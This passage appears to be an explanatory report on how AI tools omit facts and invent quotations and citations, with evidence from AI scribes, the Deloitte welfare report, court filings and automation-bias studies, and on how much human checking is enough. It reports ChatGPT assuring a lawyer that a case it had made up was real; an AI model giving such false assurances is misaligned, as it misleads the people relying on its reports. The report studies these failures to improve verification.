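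A test on known cases would probably have caught the fault at the start. The first audit classed about 16% of the real references it extracted as phantoms. If İlter had first run it on 20 references known to be genuine, each from a different paper, it would have had about a 97% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The advocacy group guards against the same fault by searching for known phrases.

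### Omission: what AI note-takers leave out

The best evidence on omissions in deployed products comes from AI scribes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, US clinic visits, and scenarios the researchers wrote. Notes from this study also served as the real-world test of the omission checker described earlier.

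Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for a different type of error on most passes, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. Of these, 5,898 seemed important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one against the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Omissions made up 143 of the 618, and 15.4% of notes had at least one. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice and not the diagnosis. All 53 omitted diagnoses came from one product, in both of its note formats, so the way it structures notes may be the cause.

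In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions were 54% to 86% of all errors, compared with 23% here. Part of the gap may come from the rules for accepting an error. To see how much the rules matter, Fox and colleagues had reviewers judge the same 1,295 proposed errors, from 115 notes, in four ways:

| Reviewer | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject an error if at all defensible | 9% | 28% |
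| GPT-5.5, with the same instruction | 18% | 55% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to accept what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79% | 97% |

Changing only the instructions raised the share of notes judged faulty from about a quarter to nearly all. Judgments about omissions are especially sensitive to the rules because the reviewer has to decide what the note should have contained. The strict panel accepted 25% of proposed fabrications but only 6% of proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had turned down 10 because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

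Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the results. They upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors and also judged all 13 rejected ones they saw to be genuine, so their own standard was probably closer to the lenient instruction. However, clinicians may tend to agree with errors they are shown, and the samples were too small to rule this out.

The census shows that current products leave out facts a doctor would want in the record. It can't show whether they omit such facts more often than doctors do, because no doctor wrote notes on the same consultations. Nor did anyone measure how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing. The lead author works at Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject. However, Fox and colleagues published their prompts and all 618 findings for others to check.

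An organisation that uses AI to summarise its consultation meetings might report that 5% of the summaries omit something important. That figure is hard to interpret unless the organisation also states who decided what was important and whether a point mentioned in the wrong section counted as an omission.

### Quotation: the Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000. It quoted a judge in a case about unlawful welfare debts as writing that "the burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence", credited the words to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, and misspelled the judge's name.

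Documents that the department, DEWR, released under freedom of information law include a journalist's list of errors in the report. The quotation was not in the orders, which had no paragraph 25 or 26. A second quotation was real but came from paragraph 9, not 30. The case number given in three places belonged to an unrelated migration case. The report also cited books and articles that did not exist.

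Christopher Rudge, an academic who works on welfare law, found the errors, including the invented quotation. He told the Accounting Times that he recognised the titles as fake because "I work in the area and I know my colleagues' work". The first newspaper story appeared seven weeks after the report's date.

Three days before the report was due, a department official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with footnotes and page numbers. Nine concerned broken links, and none concerned whether a cited work existed or a quotation was accurate.

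In another set of released letters, DEWR says Deloitte staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. Deloitte accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but not for these tasks. It asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11.

In its first correction, Deloitte revised the footnotes and the summary of the court case, and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the new version. On its page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department (DEWR) called the changes "a small number of corrections". Karp (2025) then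 reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors, and the department replaced it again in February 2026, according to DEWR's current page. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed its review processes.

Human checking was also imperfect. One of the released documents is a table with a check of each reference. The entry for footnote 79 marks the citation of an Ombudsman's report as wrong, because the report was number 2 of 2017, not number 3. The entry for footnote 85 marks the same wrong number as accurate.

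The letters don't include the prompts or the name of the model that handled the citations. It is unclear whether the model was given the court orders or generated the citations without them, and those are very different tasks. The case is better evidence about review than about models, because a large firm and a government department both handled the report and both missed a false quotation that anyone could have caught by checking the orders.

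### Quotation: a book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Within weeks, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the parts its reporters reviewed. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as he stated in the acknowledgements. He called the errors an accident, took responsibility for them and said he was working with his editors on corrections.

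The reporters checked by asking the people quoted. Their answers cover several of the faults that a quotation check has to separate:

- The journalist Kara Swisher said that she had never said the words credited to her.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations from her book were not in it, and that she disagreed with them.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the quoted words, but in a radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
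- The philosopher Lee McIntyre had written the first part of his quotation but not the second. He thought the whole would have been a fair paraphrase without quotation marks.

A search of the cited books would have flagged the last three, and also the first if Swisher's words had come with a source. But a failed search couldn't have shown that Broussard's words were real and Barrett's were invented. McIntyre's case shows that a false quotation may agree with its supposed author's views, so a reader who knows those views may not notice it.

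Many of the book's quotations were accurate, and the Times did not report how many it had checked. Rosenbaum did not say which tool produced which quotation, or whether he had given the tools the sources.

### Quotation: AI assistants and court filings

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined how AI assistants answer news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers, checking, among other things, whether any direct quotations matched their sources.

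Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. The most common kind was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a claim that the cited page did not support, followed by accuracy (20%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. In one answer, Gemini quoted a French radio programme but changed the tense of a verb and added "non, non" to the end. The result still looked like a verbatim quotation, and the journalist caught the changes by comparing it with the station's transcript.

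The 45% covers missing context and opinions presented as fact as well as misquotation, and it depends on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The judges worked for the news organisations whose work the assistants used, and some may have been stricter than other readers. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. That suggests quick improvement, and these figures are now more than a year old.

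Court filings have the longest public record of invented quotations and citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Courts and professional bodies have since issued rules in response to such filings, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about them. A filing enters the database only after a court has addressed the problem, so the database does not show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors. LePhantomCite also found misquoted court decisions in briefs written before lawyers had language models.

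### Why reported failures can't give a failure rate

A newspaper has a story when a consulting firm invents a judge's words, but not when a firm checks its quotations and they all match. Suppose that a share f of AI-assisted documents contains a serious error, that a faulty document becomes news with probability r, and that a sound one does so with probability s. The share of news stories that are about failures is then

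$$\frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)s}$$

If one faulty document in 20 becomes news, but only one sound document in 10,000, then 91% of the stories will be about failures when 2% of documents are faulty, and 99% when 20% are. A tenfold difference in the failure rate hardly changes that share. The Deloitte report and Rosenbaum's book therefore show that such errors get through, but they are almost no evidence of how often.

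Reports can also make errors look rarer than they are, because many go unnoticed. Errors that are easy to disprove are more likely to come to light. Anyone with the court orders could show that the judge's words were not there, and Swisher could deny hers in a text message. Someone has to count again to disprove a count, and has to know what is missing to find an omission. This is probably why quotations dominate the public cases, rather than because models are worse at quoting than at counting. Embarrassing cases, such as false quotations in a book about truth, also get more publicity.

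The EBU study, the scribe census and İlter's second audit are more useful for judging frequency, because they also counted the items without errors. More than half of the assistants' answers had no significant problem, about two thirds of the medical notes had no confirmed error, and 46 of the 50 survey papers had no fabricated references. But these studies measured different things, and many of İlter's papers may have been written without AI. None of the studies sampled the work of organisations that audit policy documents, so nobody knows how often such an audit contains a wrong count or a false claim that something is missing.

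The age of the models matters as well. The VA's tool ran on models that were already old in early 2025, and the EBU tested free assistants available in mid-2025. The accounts of the Texas and Rosenbaum cases don't give model versions, and the released letters don't identify the model behind Deloitte's faulty citations. Only the scribe census tested products as they were in the summer of 2026, and its authors could not get version numbers from the companies.

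Newer models would probably make some of these errors less often, such as altering a sentence while copying it, but they would not have prevented several others. Lavingia's code cut the contracts short before they reached the model, and İlter's software damaged the references before any check began. Castillo's question had no single right answer without a definition of "discuss".

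## How much checking by people is enough

Having a person check the work is the usual remedy for errors like the false quotation in the Deloitte report, but people also misreport sources and often miss errors in material a machine has given them. The advocacy group has to allow for both problems when it decides how much checking the food strategy needs.

### What people get wrong on their own

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared a total of 32,074 quotations in medical publications with the sources they cited. "Quotation" here means any claim credited to a source, usually in the writer's own words, so the results measure accurate reporting rather than exact copying.

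About 16.9% of the claims were wrong, and 8.0% were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. The rest were smaller errors, such as citing a source for "42 patients" when it described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some citations of articles that merely repeated the original finding. At these rates, a policy report with 60 claims credited to sources would have about ten errors, five of them serious.

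Error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could have a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The claims date from 1984 to 2022, so people made nearly all of these errors without a language model. The error rate did not fall over that time.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

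$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the seven studies that reported it, kappa averaged 0.73, which researchers usually call good. If two reviewers each flag 17 of 100 claims as wrong, they would agree on about 72 claims by chance and on about 92 with a kappa of 0.73. Most of that agreement is on claims that neither flagged. Both flag about 13 claims, and each flags about 4 that the other passed, so they disagree on about 8 of the 21 claims that at least one flagged.

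Finding every relevant item is harder still. The best evidence comes from systematic reviews, which try to find all the studies on a question. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites three studies of people who judged studies' eligibility from their titles and abstracts. Single reviewers missed between 10% and 53% of the eligible studies, while pairs missed an estimated 0% to 1%. A pair does better because each person catches some of what the other misses. If two people work independently and each misses 30%, together they will miss only 30% of 30%, or 9%.

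### How well people catch a machine's errors

Reviewers who check a plausible answer from a machine tend to rely on it too much and to discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools.

In the most useful experiment for auditors, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and planted several kinds of errors.

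| What was wrong with the figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules shown on the screen | 31% |

Even with the source on the same screen as the claim, nearly one in five workers missed a wrong digit. Comparing a quotation with its source is much like spotting a wrong digit, but deciding whether a passage belongs in a category is more like applying the rules, where workers missed about two errors in three. Workers could also be too suspicious. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, which they could recognize as correct only if they knew about two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity.

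A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptical ones did. When workers had to type in a correction for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Whether the first three statements were all correct or all incorrect had no effect on later answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early experience of a system strongly shapes how people use it, but ten tables may be too few to build up trust.

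More than half of the scored statements were wrong, far more than in a good draft. Checkers may well be less alert when errors are rare, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

Even experts can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Rating a lesson takes judgement, so this result is more relevant to checking category counts than to checking quotations.

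Many errors also remain because nobody checks for them. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. One had received four quotations from a paper and checked one, whose two halves were in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The researcher concluded "So it's correct" and didn't check the other three. Unless the quotation marked the gap, it was a merged quotation and should have raised doubts. Six of the 16 noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further, in some cases because the error did not matter for their purpose.

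Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have skipped only passages that rarely contain errors, but the survey can't distinguish them from clinicians who were careless.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on a machine's answer if they decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations can make people rely on the answer more, but they help when it is easy to verify. Staff should therefore look for the quoted sentence in the strategy before reading the model's judgement of it, and the model should give a page number rather than an argument.

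In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public and West Point cadets made an identification themselves before an AI system advised them. The public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%. The experiment measured only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they noticed problems the AI had not flagged, such as two uses of "food security" missing from a model's list.

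### How many items to check

If the group has a model label 900 paragraphs, it can check a random sample and work out how many errors the rest might contain. Suppose a share p of all the labels is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

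If n sampled items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% for a sample of 300, 3% for 100 and 10% for 30. It rises to about 4.7/n if the sample contains one error and 6.3/n if it contains two, so with two errors in 300 items the limit is about 2.1%.

The rule assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for drug side effects, warns that a count of zero means little unless the search for problems was thorough. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a checker catches a share c of the errors, the limit becomes

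$$p \approx \frac{3}{nc}$$

Beck and colleagues found that checkers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules. If a checker finds no errors in 300 items, the sample supports an error rate under 1.2% at the first catch rate, but only under 3.2% at the second. A group can measure its own checker's catch rate by planting a few errors in the sample.

The items must also be chosen at random from the whole set, because errors cluster. In İlter's audit of 9,012 references in 50 papers, 11 of the 13 fabricated references were in just two papers, and 46 papers had none. If an auditor had checked every reference in ten randomly chosen papers, about 1,800 in all, there would have been a 40% chance of picking none of the four papers with fabrications. If the auditor had instead checked 1,800 references chosen at random from all 50 papers, the chance of missing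 all 13 fabrications would have been about 5%. In the same way, the group will learn more by checking a hundred paragraphs from across the strategy than a hundred from chapter 2.

Checking a random sample can put an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't show that there are no errors. Thirteen of those 9,012 references were fabricated, and a random sample of 300 would have missed all of them about 65% of the time. A checker who found none could have correctly reported an error rate under 1%, with all 13 fabrications still in the papers.

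### Estimating what a search missed

An elusion sample gives an estimate of the items that a search missed.

Suppose the group wants to count the paragraphs about people's access to food. A model flags 140 of the strategy's 900 paragraphs, and staff read them and reject 20, which leaves 120. A person then reads 100 paragraphs drawn at random from the 760 that the model did not flag and finds 2 that it should have flagged. At that 2% rate, the model would have missed about 15 of the 760. The estimated total is 135, and the model's recall is 120 out of 135, or 89%.

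Because the sample contained only two misses, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of missed paragraphs is wide, from 2 to 50, which puts recall between 71% and 98%. If the person had found no misses, the 3/n rule would put the total below about 23 and recall above 84%. To claim it had found at least 95% of the paragraphs, a group would have to read several hundred more paragraphs.

An elusion sample is of little use for finding a topic that appears only once. A random sample of 60 of the strategy's 300 pages has a one in five chance of including page 231, the only page on school meals.

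A second method compares two independent searches. Suppose the group wants every mention of small farmers in any wording. A staff member's text search finds 180, a model reading section by section finds 150, and 135 mentions are on both lists. The model found 135 of the staff member's 180, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the mentions, then its 150 is 75% of the total, which is 200. In general,

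$$N = \frac{A \times B}{M}$$

where A and B are the numbers found by each search, M is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total. The two lists together contain 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 mentions, so the searches missed about 5.

Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many deaths or infections are missing from official registers. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses it this way, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to literature searches. A common variant, given in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result to allow for small samples. It also gives 200 here.

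The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that finding an item in one doesn't change the probability of finding it in the other. This assumption often fails. Suppose another 40 mentions are on scanned pages that the extraction software could not read, and both searches use the extracted text. The searches still find 180 and 150 mentions, with 135 in common, so the estimate is still 200. But the true total is 240, and the searches missed 45 mentions rather than 5. Two language models are also likely to miss the same unusual phrases.

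The estimate can also be too high. If one person concentrates on the first half of the strategy and another on the second half, they may find 100 mentions each with only 10 in common, and the formula gives a total of 1,000. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when searches tend to find the same items and too high when they tend to find different ones.

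The numbers alone don't show which case applies. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes earlier work saying that nobody can test the assumption directly. Epidemiologists therefore advise using three or more sources. For a group with only two sources, the best precaution is to make the searches as different as possible, for instance by running a text search of the extracted file and having a person read the PDF.

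The other conditions are easier to meet. Staff must first remove wrong hits, because they inflate the total. If 18 of the text search's 180 hits were about something else, the correct estimate would be 162 × 150 / 135 = 180 mentions. They must also match the lists by page and sentence, so that two mentions in one paragraph aren't counted as one. If mentions in tables are much harder to find than mentions in the text, the group should estimate the two separately and add the results.

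### What courts and systematic reviewers require

Courts have gone furthest in requiring human checks, because invented citations reached them early. On November 20, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit posted a rule on filings prepared with AI. Lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by disregarding the affected argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal, imposing fines or making the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees.

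The draft version went further than citations. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, lists four things a person had to check:

- that the cited decisions and other sources exist
- that the quotations are correct
- that the references and the legal analysis are sound
- that the document meets procedural and ethical rules

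Other US courts have their own versions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing to include a statement signed by everyone who helped draft it, whether or not they used AI. If AI drafted any of the wording, even wording that someone later edited, they certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy and that all the legal citations are real. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify independently all citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI tools produce, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Florida's Supreme Court has also issued a rule on the subject, Rabb (2026) reported in June in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*.

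These requirements concern things that appear in a filing, such as a case name or a quoted sentence. They are a good model for checking quotations but offer little guidance on checking counts or finding what a document leaves out.

Systematic reviewers deal with a problem closer to omissions, since the quality of a review depends on finding the relevant studies. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, prefers two people to screen titles and abstracts but accepts one if two are not feasible. It calls two people working independently "essential" for the final decision on which studies to include, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. That paper argues for two people at both stages. It calculates that if a second person screens only half of 1,000 articles, and the two agree 90% of the time, the review could lose as many as 50 eligible articles.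 This guidance covers human reviewers and does not address whether a language model can replace one.

The court rules bind people who file documents with those courts, and Cochrane's guidance applies to Cochrane reviews. An advocacy group would follow either one by choice.

### Checks for each kind of claim

The table lists the checks that the evidence supports for each kind of claim the group might print. "Rule" means that one of the bodies just described requires the check in its own field. "Inference" means that none of these bodies requires the check, but it follows from the evidence on errors.

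| Claim | Checking by people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match count | Write down the matching rules, test the software on known phrases, and read every match | Inference |
| Category count | Have two people apply a written definition independently, and read an elusion sample | Independent decisions by two people: rule for Cochrane reviews. The rest: inference |
| Published quotation | Check every quotation against the source, with its speaker, page and surrounding text | Checking every quotation: rule in the 10th Circuit. The rest: inference |
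| Claim that something is absent | Search for other names, read the closest passages, and read the whole document or say that nobody did | Inference |
| Finding that names a person or organisation | Have two people check it separately from the source, and ask the party named | Inference |

People checking the exact-match count should spend their time on the matching rules and the tests with known phrases. Reading all 104 matches takes about ten minutes. If there are thousands of matches, the group can read a random sample of 300.

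The category count needs the most judgement, and people in the emissions experiment did worst on errors of judgement. Two staff members should therefore label the paragraphs without seeing the model's labels or each other's. If they often disagree, the definition is probably too vague, and the group should rewrite it before counting again. The group should then print a range, such as "between 120 and 170 paragraphs", because a critic could dispute a single number by relabelling one paragraph.

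Every quotation should be checked, not just a sample, because a single false one can discredit the whole report. Software should search the source for each quotation, and a person should read the paragraph around each match. When the academic researchers used the search function to look up a chatbot's claims, the search failed if the model had reworded the source, so they could not tell what a failed search meant. A quotation should match the source exactly, so if the search fails, the writer should remove the quotation marks until someone finds the exact words.

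The strongest check on the claim that the strategy never mentions allotments is for one person to read all of it, but that person could still miss a mention. The single reviewers who found 47% to 90% of eligible studies were reading short abstracts, and a 300-page strategy is more tiring to read. The group can also write to the ministry before publication and ask where the strategy covers allotments. The ministry knows the document and has good reason to find the passage if there is one. If nobody has read the whole strategy, the group should claim only that its keyword searches found no commitment on allotments.

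Findings that name people or organisations need the strictest checks because an error harms them. Suppose a group lists 50 companies that it says missed a reporting deadline, and each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the list wrongly accuses at least one company is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. An error rate that would be harmless in a count of paragraphs is too high for this list. A second checker should look up each company's filing without seeing the first checker's answer, and each company should have a chance to respond.

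Checking the food strategy takes about 15 hours of people's time. Testing the exact-match count and reading its matches takes about half an hour. Two people each spend two hours labelling the 140 flagged paragraphs and the 100 in the elusion sample, at half a minute a paragraph. Checking five quotations at five minutes each takes 25 minutes. Reading all 300 pages to check the claims of absence takes ten hours, at two minutes a page. A group that can't spare those ten hours can word those claims more cautiously instead.

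### The case for lighter checking

The strongest practical objection is cost. Lawyers who filed invented citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check them, as Liu and colleagues report. A small advocacy group has less money than a law firm, and a report that nobody has time to finish helps no one. The reply is to spend time where errors are expensive. A check is worth making if

$$p \times c \times L > t$$

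where p is the chance that the item is wrong, c is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the cost of publishing an error, and t is the cost of the check. Take a quotation with a 1% chance of being wrong, a checker who catches 82% of errors, and a check that takes five minutes. The check pays for itself if a published misquotation would cost the group more than about ten hours of work. Answering a ministry's press release, correcting the report and apologising would probably take longer than that. One wrong label among 900 paragraphs changes the total by one, so checking every label twice is rarely worthwhile.

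Skipping a check also moves the work to someone else. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers don't verify their citations, the opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to do it. For an advocacy report, the work would fall to the journalists and officials who read it.

A second objection is that people are no better than the models they check. Before anyone used a chatbot, 8% of the claims in the medical literature contained serious errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 notes drafted by a model. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the model's, so the items may not have been important enough to include. It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that doctors don't meet.

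This is a good argument against treating an unaided person as the standard, but a weak one against having people check. The same study found one fabrication in the drafts, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that reviewers find omissions harder to spot. People and software make different mistakes, so the two together catch more than either alone, except perhaps for omissions.

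Better models are the third reason to check less. Damien Charlotin, who tracks court cases with invented citations, found that their number had fallen worldwide in 2026. Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. In June, Liu and colleagues had written that the number was still growing, based on a count of more than 1,000 filings that drew partly on Charlotin's data. Both statements may be right, since Liu and colleagues' chart shows a running total, which can't fall, and Charlotin was speaking later in the year.

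If models do make fewer errors, people should check less under the cost formula, which is reasonable for labels and other items where a single error matters little. For a quotation or an accusation, checking less saves little effort, because a string search takes almost no time and an error is still serious. Better models may also make checkers less careful. The academic researcher stopped after one quotation because that check had gone well, and the clinicians who trusted their tools most checked least.

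Lawyers have also objected to certificates. When the Fifth Circuit, another US appeals court, proposed one in November 2023, many lawyers told the court it was unnecessary, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*. They argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the plan in 2024. The 10th Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had this duty but said the court kept receiving filings that broke it, InternetUA reports. The disagreement is about whether a signature makes people check, and the 10th Circuit's rule is too new to settle it.

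An organisation that audits documents regularly can use its own results to decide how much to check. If a model labels paragraphs for one strategy and people find no errors in a random sample of 300 labels, the organisation has grounds to check only a small sample on the next strategy of the same kind. If it changes the model, the definition or the file format, the old sample no longer applies, and it should check 300 again.
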